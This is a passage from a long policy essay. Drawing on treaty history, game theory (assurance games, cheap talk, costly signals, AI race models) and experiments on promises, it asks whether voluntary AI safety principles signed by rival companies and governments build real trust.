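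The managerial school would tell the two companies to clarify the wording together, which is good advice when the wording is the problem. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, which made it hard to say whether Japan had broken its promise not to fortify its Pacific islands. But Japan also built a cruiser a fifth larger than it had announced, and ambiguity doesn't explain that. Vague terms can make an honest party look like a cheat and can also let a cheat claim that it misunderstood.

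The best-known failure of this kind is the Basic Principles agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. According to *American Foreign Relations*, the text papered over the conflicting interests central to their rivalry. Researchers have studied this mechanism more closely in river treaties.

### Water between Israel and Jordan

When Israel and Jordan negotiated peace in the early 1990s, water was the last and most contentious issue. Jordan wanted Israel to recognize its water rights. Israel preferred a list of sources and quantities because it feared that a right would grow with Jordan's needs and invite claims on the Jordan River. Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein, in *The Role of Creative Language in Addressing Political Asymmetries*, describe how the negotiators used ambiguous wording to reach agreement. The treaty refers to each side's "rightful allocation", which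 sounded like a right to Jordanians but meant only the amounts in the agreement to Israelis. Some of Jordan's water would come from the Sea of Galilee, but Israel did not accept that Jordan had any claim to the lake. The treaty therefore names the source as the Jordan River just upstream of a set of gates, and the negotiators deliberately left the meaning of "Jordan River" open.

This was a good example of constructive ambiguity, and the treaty followed in October 1994. It worked because the vague wording covered a question of status while the annex specified volumes of water, so engineers could deliver the water without knowing whether Jordan had a right to the lake.

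Other parts of the annex were vague. The two countries promised to cooperate in finding Jordan another 50 million cubic metres of water a year, without saying where it would come from or who would pay, and they quarrelled about that until Israel agreed in 1997 to supply some of it temporarily. The annex also had no rule for drought. During a drought in 1999, Israel announced that it would deliver less than the agreed amount, and Jordan protested angrily before the two governments settled the matter.

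Fischhendler (2008), in *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, used the agreement to study when vagueness stops helping and becomes dangerous. He found that this happens when political and water conditions are unstable. The parties then see a request to clarify the text as being about much more than water, which makes clarifying it far harder than it would have been at the start. The difficulty doesn't rise steadily either. A disagreement can stay quiet until it passes some threshold and then escalate into conflict very quickly, though Fischhendler thinks there are early signs to watch for.

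This is one treaty between two neighbours, and it survived. Optimists can fairly say that peace was worth a quarrel over a drought clause. Another problem in international water law is more relevant to their proposal, because it involves general principles meant to help states reach detailed agreements. One principle entitles each country on a river to an equitable share of its use, and another forbids each country to harm the others. According to Chong (2024), in *Restoring the Environment Protection of International Rivers*, governments have argued for years about how the two fit together, and the uncertainty has become an obstacle to agreements on particular rivers. If an upstream country wants a dam, it can cite its equitable share and a downstream country can cite the harm, each relying on a principle the other has already accepted.

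The river cases suggest that vague wording is fairly safe when the parties have already settled who will do what and disagree only about what to call it. It is riskier when the actions themselves are left vague and circumstances change quickly. Both problems apply to the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, since software changes faster than rainfall and neither government has published anything like the annex that listed volumes of water.

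### The charge that principles forestall regulation

The most common complaint about shared principles in AI policy is that companies sign them to avoid laws. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus summed up the White House Accord as "We agree not to be regulated", according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor in Sydney, objected that the accord lets the companies define safety for themselves and sets no consequences for a breach. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still decide how much oversight they get.

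The worry is that politicians can point to a public promise after an accident. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating thousands of incidents involving their own systems, and members of Congress had introduced bills with compulsory safeguards. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who attended the White House meeting, wanted voluntary commitments instead, and that Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". But Trump opposed legislation before anyone signed the accord, so it probably gave him an argument for a position he already held.

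The 2023 commitments are a mixed precedent. According to Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count*, they were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew pledges would not be enough and followed them with an executive order. The order came within months, so the commitments did not stop the government from acting. But Trump later overrode it, and three years after the first pledges the companies were making voluntary pledges again.

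The signatories reply that they have not finished. Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei both called the accord "a start", and its text says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Amodei had also just called for regulation of every American frontier developer, with compulsory transparency and outside audits. David Sacks, who was Trump's chief adviser on AI until early 2026, was much more satisfied. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts Amodei's caution with Sacks's announcement that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. So within a day of the signing, one prominent supporter saw the accord as the beginning of regulation and another saw it as a good substitute for regulation. This disagreement will surface if Congress takes up a bill based on the accord.

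Some defenders don't regard avoiding regulation as a fault. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions open. A more practical argument, made in National Law Review, is that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete, while the principle of an independent audit would remain useful. This is a reasonable argument for flexible rules, but they need not be voluntary, since a law can require an audit without prescribing what software to use. The objection to voluntary schemes is that they cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound", as Just Security wrote of another of Trump's measures, a June 2026 order for voluntary government review of new models.

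Other critics fear that regulation will come and that the signatories will have written it. AI Central argues that if the accord becomes law, the six companies will already comply, while smaller developers will have to build teams and committees from scratch. In October 2025, Sacks himself had accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted smaller firms from its main requirements. That is a good answer about the California law, but the accord has no such exemption.

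The forestalling and capture charges cannot both be true of the same text, and there is little evidence for either so far. The forestalling charge seems stronger for now, because there is an accord but no law.

### The charge that a laggard gains time

A company or country that is behind has a good reason to praise restraint, because it catches up if the leader slows down and loses nothing if the leader ignores the appeal. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. He had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. Whatever his motives, OpenAI had reason to suspect that he wanted time to catch up, and it did not pause.

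Vice President JD Vance has been the most prominent American to raise this worry about rivalry between countries. In a May 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, he asked whether China would also stop if the United States paused, and feared that Americans might end up subject to AI controlled from Beijing. According to Sanger, the Trump administration similarly warned in September 2026 that regulation would invite China to overtake the United States. Chinese critics argue instead that a leader who proposes a common slowdown is trying to freeze its lead, which is roughly what China Daily said about Amodei.

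These are objections to pauses and binding rules, and they apply only loosely to statements of principle. The White House Accord would give a laggard very little time to catch up because, as Marcus complained, it contains nothing about slowing down. A principle endangers the leader only if the leader takes it to require a slowdown and slows down alone, as Alder did. Amodei's proposal tried to meet the objection by covering every American frontier company, so that none could gain on another by ignoring it, but it left out Chinese developers. Sacks called the accord far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. That position amounts to giving up on reassuring the rival that Vance was worried about.

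### Three points of disagreement

Optimists and sceptics disagree about whether a statement carries information when signing it requires no sacrifice. An optimist can accept everything Downs and colleagues say about shallow agreements and still find such agreements useful, because a rival may not have known what the other side already planned to do. The sceptic answers that anyone can sign, whatever they intend to do. Refusing to say something may be more revealing. At the September summit, Xi spoke of keeping AI always under human control. Sanger observes that Trump tends to repeat the rest of that sentence without those words, which alarms people who fear that the Pentagon is moving towards fully autonomous weapons. If they can learn something from the omission, they might also have learned something from hearing him say the words.

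Sources also disagree about whether an unresolved dispute gets easier or harder to settle with time. A Lawfare article on the G7 warns that leaders who do nothing now may have to act later in a hurry, without the shared trust needed for an effective response. Fischhendler's findings suggest the opposite, at least where leaders have done something vague. Much depends on what happens in the meantime. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer made the interests of the parties to the Vienna Convention more alike, while a drought left Israel and Jordan with less water to share. With AI, better tests could make promises easier to check, but a sudden advance by one side could make that side unwilling to promise anything.

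The remaining disagreement is about whether signatories act differently after signing. Counting kept promises will not settle it, and any compliance score for AI companies is open to the objection about Haydn and Mahler. A change in behaviour would be stronger evidence. For example, a company that had refused to let outsiders test its unreleased models might sign a statement in favour of such tests and then allow them, at some disadvantage to itself.

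## Can words that cost nothing change what a rival believes?

A company's signature on a statement of principles is weak evidence of its honesty if dishonest companies would sign it too. A simple calculation shows how weak this evidence is, and how much stronger the evidence from an expensive act can be.

Suppose again that two invented companies, Alder and Birch, each have a new model nearly ready. Alder is trustworthy, meaning that it would rather both companies held back for testing than race ahead while Birch waited. Its payoffs are:

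| | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Alder races** | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game. Let *p* be Alder's estimate of the probability that Birch will hold back. Alder's expected payoff is 4*p* if it holds back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, if it races. Holding back is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, so Alder should hold back only if *p* is at least 2/3. At even odds Alder races, although it would prefer that neither company did.

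Alder does not know whether Birch is trustworthy, and initially thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. A trustworthy Birch has the same payoffs as Alder. An untrustworthy Birch would get 5 from racing alone, so it will race whatever Alder does. For simplicity, we assume that a trustworthy Birch will hold back. This is optimistic, because it has the same doubts about Alder and might race too.

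Birch now signs a statement in favour of testing. Suppose that 95 percent of trustworthy companies would sign it, and 90 percent of untrustworthy ones. If there were 100 companies of each kind, 185 would sign and 95 of those would be trustworthy, so a signatory has about a 51 percent chance of being trustworthy. Alder still races, because the signature would have changed its decision only if it had already thought Birch about 65 percent likely to be trustworthy.

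More statements of the same kind would not help much. Even if each gave new information, Alder would need thirteen of them to get from 1/2 to 2/3. In practice, a company that signed the first insincerely would probably sign the other twelve too.

Alder would learn more from a refusal. Only 5 of the trustworthy companies refuse, compared with 10 of the untrustworthy ones, so Alder's estimate of the probability that Birch is trustworthy would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. This assumes that Birch had the chance to sign and did not refuse simply because it disliked the drafting.

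Suppose instead that Birch delays its finished model for three months so that outsiders can test it. If 95 percent of trustworthy companies would do this but only 30 percent of untrustworthy ones would, Alder's belief that Birch is trustworthy rises to 95/125, or 0.76, and Alder holds back. Alder would still hold back if 47 percent of untrustworthy companies imitated the delay.

These percentages are invented, but only their ratio matters. If Alder starts from even odds, a statement can persuade it only if a trustworthy company is at least twice as likely to sign as an untrustworthy one. Anyone who expects a statement to build trust between suspicious rivals therefore needs to explain why so many insincere companies would refuse to sign.

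### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a promise can be uninformative even when each side knows that the other prefers mutual restraint.

Suppose Alder knows that Birch is trustworthy, and Birch promises to hold back. If Birch means it, it wants Alder to believe the promise, because Birch will get 4 if Alder holds back too and 0 if Alder races. If Birch plans to race because it doubts Alder, it still wants Alder to believe the promise, because it will get 3 if Alder holds back and 2 if Alder races. Birch would make the same promise in both cases, so Alder learns nothing from it. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

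The argument depends on Birch getting more from racing alone than from racing against Alder. If Birch got only 1 from racing alone and planned to race, it would want Alder to race too, so it would have no reason to mislead Alder. But a company that rushes out a model would usually rather have the market to itself.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two qualities that make a message credible. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to do what it said. When two friends want to eat together and one tells the other which restaurant she is going to, her message has both qualities. A promise of restraint in a prisoner's dilemma has neither. Birch's promise to Alder is not self-signaling, but it is self-committing, because if Alder believes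 it, Birch gets 4 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it.

Farrell and Rabin take Aumann's objection seriously but suspect that talk would still "do a good deal" to help players in this position. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that the timing of the speaker's decision matters. If Birch has already decided to race, it will say whatever is useful, and Aumann's objection holds. If Birch speaks before deciding, it may expect Alder to believe it, and then its best choice is to keep its word. Charness tested both orders in the laboratory and found that the order did seem to matter. A company that endorses outside testing before setting a release date is therefore easier to believe than one that does so afterward.

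Charness considers both positions internally consistent, and game theory alone doesn't determine which is right. There is also always what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which Alder ignores everything Birch says, so Birch has no reason to choose its words with care, and Alder is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd when the speaker has no motive to lie. They think people start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Ignoring the other side seems less absurd when two governments have each heard many empty promises from the other.

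Competition law offers some practical support for Farrell and Rabin, because it disapproves of competitors talking about prices. By Aumann's reasoning, a manufacturer that tells another, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine," gives its rival no reason to believe the offer, since it would like the rival to cut production whether or not it means to do the same. Farrell and Rabin nevertheless think experiments and common sense generally support the law's disapproval. The parallel with AI companies isn't exact. Manufacturers deal with each other year after year and can often see a rival's prices, whereas much of what an AI company does before a release is hidden.

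### Why a vague statement may be easier to believe

Farrell and Rabin also describe a result by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that offers a more respectable reason for vague wording than hiding a dispute. A government might want its rival to think it slightly more worried about AI accidents than it is, so that the rival takes more care, but not so worried that the rival expects it to put its forces on alert. If the government reported its worry on a scale from 0 to 100, the rival would subtract something for exaggeration. The government would then add the same amount, so no exact figure would be credible.

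If a mildly worried government can say only that it is "concerned" or "gravely concerned", it may truthfully choose "concerned" because the other phrase is too strong for its purpose. The more the two sides' interests differ, the less precise their credible statements can be. A vague joint text may therefore reflect how much two rivals can honestly tell each other, but its vagueness also limits how much anyone can learn from it.

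Rivals may also agree that restraint is needed but want different kinds. Alder might want both companies to delay their largest models, while Birch wants both to stop giving models access to the internet. Farrell and Rabin compare this to a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to go to the opera or a boxing match. Both people are sincere, but they can still spend much of the evening arguing.

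Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, found that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when one side is strictly better informed than the other. This supports continuing dialogues more strongly than it supports a declaration that leaders make once and never discuss again.

### How talk could prevent an arms race

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) makes the strongest theoretical case for cheap talk. It describes a situation in which two rivals are certain to arm if they cannot communicate, and almost certain not to if they can.

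Alder's payoffs fit Baliga and Sjöström's model. Mutual restraint gives Alder 4. Racing subtracts 2 and being ahead adds 1, so racing alone gives it 3. Falling behind subtracts 4, which leaves 0. In the model, the amount that racing subtracts can differ between sides, and each side knows only its own. That amount can reflect money or moral reluctance. If racing subtracts less than being ahead adds, a side is a committed racer, meaning it will race no matter what its rival does.

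Fear can spread even when the temptation to race is much smaller. Suppose being ahead is worth only 0.15, and the cost of racing is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 3. Only 5 percent of companies are then committed racers. The other 95 percent would hold back if they were sure their rival would, but they are not sure. A company whose cost is only slightly above 0.15 will not accept even a 5 percent risk of falling behind, so it races too. Such companies raise the share of racers to 11 percent. That is enough to alarm companies with somewhat higher costs, and the share rises to 20 percent, then 30, 44, 61 and 84, until everyone races. The sequence takes no time, because every company can work it out in advance.

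The same thing happens however rare the committed racers are, as long as the costs satisfy what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. If *F*(*c*) is the share of companies whose cost is no more than *c*, and *d* is the loss from falling behind, then *F*(*c*) × *d* must be at least *c* at every level of cost. This means enough companies must be at or below each cost level to alarm those just above it. If there are too few low-cost companies, the fear stops spreading before it reaches everyone.

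Now let both companies make a statement before they act, either a conciliatory one ("Dove") or an aggressive one ("Hawk"). One might hope that peaceful companies would say Dove and aggressive ones Hawk. But saying Hawk would only provoke the rival, so aggressive companies would want to say Dove as well. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arrangement of this kind ends in a certain arms race. The one that works is stranger:

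| Type of company | Cost of racing | Statement | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Lowest | Dove | Races |
| Fairly tough | Somewhat higher | Hawk | Holds back if the other also said Hawk, otherwise races |
| Normal | Highest | Dove | Holds back if the other also said Dove, otherwise races |

Very tough companies say Dove so that they can take normal ones by surprise. Fairly tough companies say Hawk because they care most about doing the same as their rival. They accept a higher chance of a race in return for knowing what the rival will do, because both companies hold back if both say Hawk, and both race if only one does. When both say Dove, each knows that the other is not fairly tough. Fear can then no longer spread through fairly tough companies to normal ones, and normal companies can accept the remaining risk that their rival is very tough.

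As the gain from being ahead shrinks towards nothing, almost every company becomes normal and the probability of an arms race approaches zero, but the gain has to become very small. With the payoffs above, Baliga and Sjöström's equations imply that both companies hold back about 45 percent of the time if 5 percent of companies are committed racers, 66 percent if 1 percent are, and 87 percent if 0.1 percent are. In the last case, being ahead is worth 0.003 and falling behind means a loss of 4. This assumption suits nuclear launch decisions better than AI development, because few people who run AI companies would say that being ahead is worth so little.

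The result depends on several other assumptions. Every company would rather race than fall behind, and it can't infer anything about its rival's cost from its own, though in practice news that a model had become much more profitable would tempt both companies at once. The companies decide only once, and they agree on which words count as Dove. They also have to settle on the good equilibrium. The babbling equilibrium still exists, and so does one in which the companies listen to each other but hold back only about half the time, even when committed racers are extremely rare.

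Even in the good equilibrium, some normal companies trust a very tough one and suffer for it. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler as an insincere dove, who in 1935 agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one without intending to keep the agreement. They show that talk cannot remove this danger without making an arms race certain again, because a committed racer will never reveal itself voluntarily. They also say that talk is useless when moving first brings a large advantage, since the rivals are then probably in a prisoner's dilemma.

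In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) add a third party that wants conflict and find that its messages can make the other two more afraid of each other.

The 2004 model gives only qualified support to the kind of statement rivals usually sign. The word "Dove" reassures normal companies only because fairly tough ones refuse to say it. If a statement were so mild that fairly tough companies would sign it too, signing would no longer distinguish them from normal ones, and everyone would race as before.

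### Why a sacrifice is not always reassuring

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) studies costly signals instead of talk. It finds that two trustworthy sides can reassure each other if trustworthy sides are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A costly signal that both types would be equally willing to send would not help a rival tell them apart.

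Suppose Alder will hold back if Birch convinces it that Birch can be trusted, and race otherwise. If Birch fails, both race and Birch gets a payoff of 2. If Birch succeeds, it gets 4 if it is trustworthy and 5 if it is untrustworthy, because an untrustworthy Birch then races alone. Alder's trust is therefore worth 2 to a trustworthy Birch and 3 to an untrustworthy one. If Birch had to join a safety association to win that trust, both types would pay a fee of 1.5, but only the untrustworthy type would pay 2.5.

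So Alder cannot identify trustworthy companies by whether they pay a fee that is the same for everyone, and in this example that test can select the wrong ones. For an act to reassure Alder completely, a trustworthy Birch must lose less than 2 by it and an untrustworthy Birch more than 3. A large donation to safety research would not work, because it costs both the same. Delaying a finished model might work, since a company determined to get ahead has more to lose from a three-month delay.

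Risk can separate the two types in a similar way. If Birch shows Alder's engineers its unreleased model, it risks losing secrets to a rival that gives nothing back. A company that badly wants mutual restraint may accept that risk for a chance of getting it. A company that plans to race anyway has less reason to value a deal, although it could still gain by luring Alder into one. Kydd's condition requires the desire for mutual restraint to be stronger than the temptation to lure Alder into a deal.

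A company may have no way to show that it is sincere, because a small gesture is easy to imitate and a large one may be too dangerous even for a sincere company. International relations scholars disagree about how often a state can find a gesture in between. Some think peaceful states should always be able to, while offensive realists think states have to assume the worst about each other. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, and the signals changed participants' behaviour in the directions he predicted.

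Talk can also become risky because of how others react to it. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) models a crisis in which a threatened state can give in or stand firm, but can also build arms, change alliances or strike first. A government that makes a threat risks provoking these reactions, so it has a reason not to threaten idly. In this model, an adversary's words can therefore change what a state believes about the adversary's intentions.

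*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* finds a similar effect in commerce. If firms under heavy competitive pressure make expensive changes because they expect two countries to cooperate, leaders who sincerely want cooperation can show it just by saying so. In AI, a statement would remain cheap talk unless it led someone to spend money, for example if chipmakers redesigned products for a promised inspection scheme.

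### Voluntary pledges in a model of the AI race

The models so far apply to rivals in general, but *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between AI developers specifically. Pairs of developers compete for a large prize over many rounds. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one saves that money and moves faster, but it may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has won. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning the most, without reasoning about each other's motives.

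The outcome depends on the speed gained by cutting corners and the risk of disaster. At a speed of 1.5 there are three ranges of risk:

- Below 33 percent, unsafe development spreads, and developers as a group do better with it than with safe development.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, they would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe development still spreads.
- Above 78 percent, safe development is better for everyone and spreads without help.

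For any speed *s*, the two boundaries are at a risk of 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).

The middle range contains both games that matter for trust. An unsafe developer that races a safe one can take the whole prize instead of sharing it. If we ignore the small earnings along the way, this has a higher expected payoff than mutual safety when the risk is below about 67 percent, so developers in that part of the range face a prisoner's dilemma. Between 67 and 78 percent, they face an assurance game. At a risk of 73 percent, for example, a developer like Alder needs to be about two-thirds sure that its rival will be safe before choosing safety itself. Reassurance alone could help in this narrow range, but not in the much wider prisoner's dilemma range below it.

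Han and colleagues then let developers make a pledge before they race. The pledge takes effect only if both sides accept, and a developer that breaks it loses speed as a penalty. Either the other developer or an outside institution can impose the penalty, but a developer that imposes it also slows itself down. Nobody punishes a developer that openly refuses to pledge.

When the penalty for breaking a pledge is effective, developers that refuse to pledge and race openly prevail if the risk is low. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the developers that do best pledge, keep their word and punish cheats. They also act unsafely towards anyone who won't pledge, so refusing doesn't bring an easy win. At higher risks, developers are safe without a pledge. If punishing a cheat harms the punisher too much, some developers that pledge and then cheat survive.

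The alternative is to punish all unsafe development, whether or not the developer has made a pledge. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares both policies with having no penalties. Punishing all unsafe development reduces unsafe behaviour at medium risk, but it also suppresses fast development at low risk, where speed is beneficial in the model. Punishing broken pledges reduces unsafe behaviour at medium risk without that side effect.

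This is a good argument for voluntary pledges with penalties, but it gives little support to pledges without them, and most statements of shared principles have none. If nobody punishes cheating, a developer that signs and then cuts corners does as well against an honest signatory as any unsafe developer does against a safe one. At risks between 33 and 67 percent, it does better than it would by keeping its word, so even signatories that would like everyone to be safe have a reason to cheat.

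The model also leaves out much of what makes AI promises difficult. In it, developers recognize unsafe conduct when it happens and agree on what "unsafe" means, and disasters hurt only the developer that caused them. That is why a 30 percent risk of disaster can be acceptable in the model at a speed of 1.5, a conclusion that would not hold if the disaster also harmed the public. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could make developers comply, but the United States and China have no common court to enforce one.

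### What is left for evidence to decide

Game theory shows that words alone cannot produce restraint in a prisoner's dilemma played once without penalties. Whether they do in an assurance game depends on how people interpret promises, which we cannot learn from better mathematics.

The payoffs are also uncertain. Farrell and Rabin cite studies in which people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes behave as if they would prefer to cooperate with someone who cooperates, so in effect they are playing an assurance game. The studies don't show whether the head of an AI company, or a government, would do the same with billions of dollars at stake. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that they treat each country as a single person, although a real government contains people who want different things and may try to wreck a negotiation.

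None of these models covers the problem Israel and Jordan had with their water treaty, because each side in the models knows what it means to race or hold back. Researchers have to study what people do after making a promise to find out how often rivals interpret it differently, and whether that undoes any trust that signing it created.

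## What experiments on promises and trust have found

For decades, psychologists and economists have had strangers play prisoner's dilemmas and let some of them talk first. Purely selfish players would ignore the conversation, since it changes nobody's payoffs. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analysed 35 years of these experiments and found that people who could talk cooperated significantly more. Monetary stakes also had the opposite effect to the one pure selfishness predicts, and cooperation depended on influences it leaves out, such as the content of the instructions.

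*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 experimental results to measure how much communication increases cooperation in social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma and similar games for larger groups. On average, communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If willingness to cooperate follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate was more cooperative than about 84 percent of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion (more cooperative than about 89 percent) but only 0.46 for written messages (about 68 percent). It was stronger in larger groups, which is mildly encouraging for an accord among six companies.

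Talking in person might work better because it makes strangers feel closer, lets them make promises, or helps them judge whether the other person is the cooperative sort. In an experiment designed to separate these explanations, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015, *The Sources of the Communication Gap*) found that face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attribute roughly 74 percent of that increase to people judging their partners and acting accordingly, which leaves about 15 points for everything else, including promises.

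Trump and Xi may therefore have learned more about each other from meeting in Shenzhen than from the principle they reportedly agreed on. But they may be harder to read than students in a laboratory, because they have advisers and prepared remarks and have spent their careers controlling what their faces show. The officers and officials who have to decide how far to trust the other country also mostly see only the words, not the meeting.

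### Promises that people wrote themselves

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) studied written promises with 460 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Player A could end the game at once, which gave both players $5, or trust player B. B could then either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid A $12 unless it came up one. An A who got nothing couldn't tell whether B had cheated or the die had come up one. Similarly, when a rival's model causes an accident, a company can't tell whether the rival broke its word or had bad luck.

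Each pair played once, so B had no reputation to protect. In some sessions, B could write A a note before either of them chose. In others, A could write to B. In some, ending the game paid each player $7 instead of $5.

| Payment for ending the game | Who could write | A trusted B | B chose to roll | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Nobody | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 | B | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $5 | A | 67% | 39% | 26% |
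| $7 | Nobody | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | B | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Notes from B made cooperation much more common, even though B was free to ignore them afterwards. Notes from A made no significant difference, so A asking B to behave well was not a substitute for B saying they would.

Of the 91 B's who could write, 48 said they intended to roll. Of those 48, 79 percent rolled, compared with 33 percent of the others. Honest people may be more willing to make promises, but that can't explain the whole difference, because 57 percent of all B's rolled when they could write, compared with 34 percent when nobody could.

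The B's who made no promise either left the paper blank or sent what Charness and Dufwenberg classed as empty talk, a message with no statement of intent. As a group, they rolled about as often as B's who had no chance to write, and their partners trusted them about as often. Most shared-principle statements are more like empty talk than like the promises.

### Why people keep their word

Charness and Dufwenberg explain the result by guilt aversion, the idea that people dislike letting others down and feel guiltier the more they think someone expects of them. Suppose B feels *g* dollars' worth of guilt for every dollar by which A's payoff falls short of what A expected, and B believes that A thinks B will roll with probability *q*. A roll is worth $10 to A on average, so B thinks A expects 10*q* dollars. Cheating gains B $4 but brings 10*gq* dollars' worth of guilt, so B will roll if 10*gq*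 is more than 4. If *g* is 0.6, B rolls only if B thinks A is more than two-thirds confident that B will roll.

B's who rolled did believe that A's expected more of them. In the $5 sessions where B could write, they put A's confidence at 73 percent on average, while B's who cheated put it at 45 percent. Some of those who rolled may have made that decision first and then assumed that others expected it.

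If people keep promises mainly to avoid the guilt of disappointing someone's expectations, a promise to a suspicious rival is less likely to hold, because a party that expects to be disbelieved won't feel very guilty about cheating. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, concludes instead that people care about keeping their word for its own sake. After players had exchanged messages, he gave some of them a new partner who had already received a promise from somebody else. The new partners expected just as much as the original ones, but players kept their own promises more often than those somebody else had made.

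*Promises as commitments* supports Vanberg with a trust game in which half the notes never reached the other player. Even when their notes weren't delivered, people who had written a promise were more trustworthy than people who had not. But trustworthy people may be more likely to write promises in the first place, so Vanberg's evidence is stronger. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* tested whether people keep promises merely to look good to outside observers. It repeated Charness and Dufwenberg's game under a double-blind procedure and got statistically indistinguishable results, which suggests that the motive is internal.

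### Ready-made promises

In a follow-up, Charness and Dufwenberg's *Broken Promises*, B could send only a bare promise or nothing. Bare promises were much less effective than the earlier free-form notes, and people behaved much as they did when nobody could send a message.

A negotiated communiqué is not ready-made in quite the same way, since officials may spend weeks arguing over its wording. But both governments sign the same text, and a reader can't tell which of them wanted a phrase and which only accepted it. To an officer who wasn't at the negotiations, a communiqué looks much more like a bare promise than a personal note, and if it states no intention, it may not even be a promise. The same is true of the White House Accord, from which an engineer at Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI that she doesn't also learn about Meta. The promises of embedded evaluators that Anthropic and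 OpenAI had made two weeks earlier were closer to the notes that worked, because each company named something it would do.

Officials who draft a communiqué may come to trust each other more than those who only read it, because the drafters have had the kind of long conversation that raises cooperation in laboratory experiments. This helps only if the drafters also have a say in what their governments do next.

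### One sentence in two different games

A ready-made sentence did work in another game. Charness tested Aumann's claim that a self-serving promise conveys nothing by having students in Barcelona play an assurance game for ten rounds with changing partners. One player in each pair received a slip of paper that read "I intend to play" and filled in one of the two choices. A total of 252 people took part across all his sessions, earning about $10 each.

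Without signals, both players chose the cooperative option in 16 percent of games. When one of them could signal before choosing, the figure rose to 86 percent. The risk of cooperating made little difference. Charness used three sets of payoffs, under which a player should cooperate only if at least 67, 83 or 88 percent sure that the other would. With signals, both players cooperated in 84, 88 and 86 percent of games respectively. The 67 percent threshold is the same as Alder's, and a signal of one handwritten letter was usually enough for both players to cooperate.

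The result was much less reliable when the sender had to choose before signaling. Both players cooperated in 38 percent of those games, and the groups diverged. Two of the six groups cooperated almost all the time, two almost never did, and two were still mixed at the end. In Charness's most cautious statistical test, these results did not differ significantly from those without signals.

He then used the same kind of slip in a prisoner's dilemma. Senders announced that they would cooperate 79 percent of the time, but only about one in ten of those senders then cooperated, and their partners cooperated about as rarely. Both players cooperated in only 2 of 90 games. A standard sentence therefore worked when a sender who expected to be believed had a reason to keep it, but hardly at all when the sender did better by breaking it.

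The 86 percent gives reasonable support for optimism, but only one player in each pair could send a signal, whereas rivals who sign a common statement both signal at once. Charness describes an earlier experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players signaled. It also used an assurance game in which each player wanted the other to cooperate, whatever its own plans. Signals raised the share of cooperative choices from 19 to 42 percent. Even when both players had announced cooperation, only half of their choices were cooperative.

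Charness had his own students play for the same payoffs with one-way signals, and both players cooperated in 84 percent of games. He suggests several possible reasons for the difference but doesn't claim to know which is right. Two simultaneous signals may be harder to interpret, a handwritten signal may be more credible than one on a computer, and students in different places may expect different things of each other.

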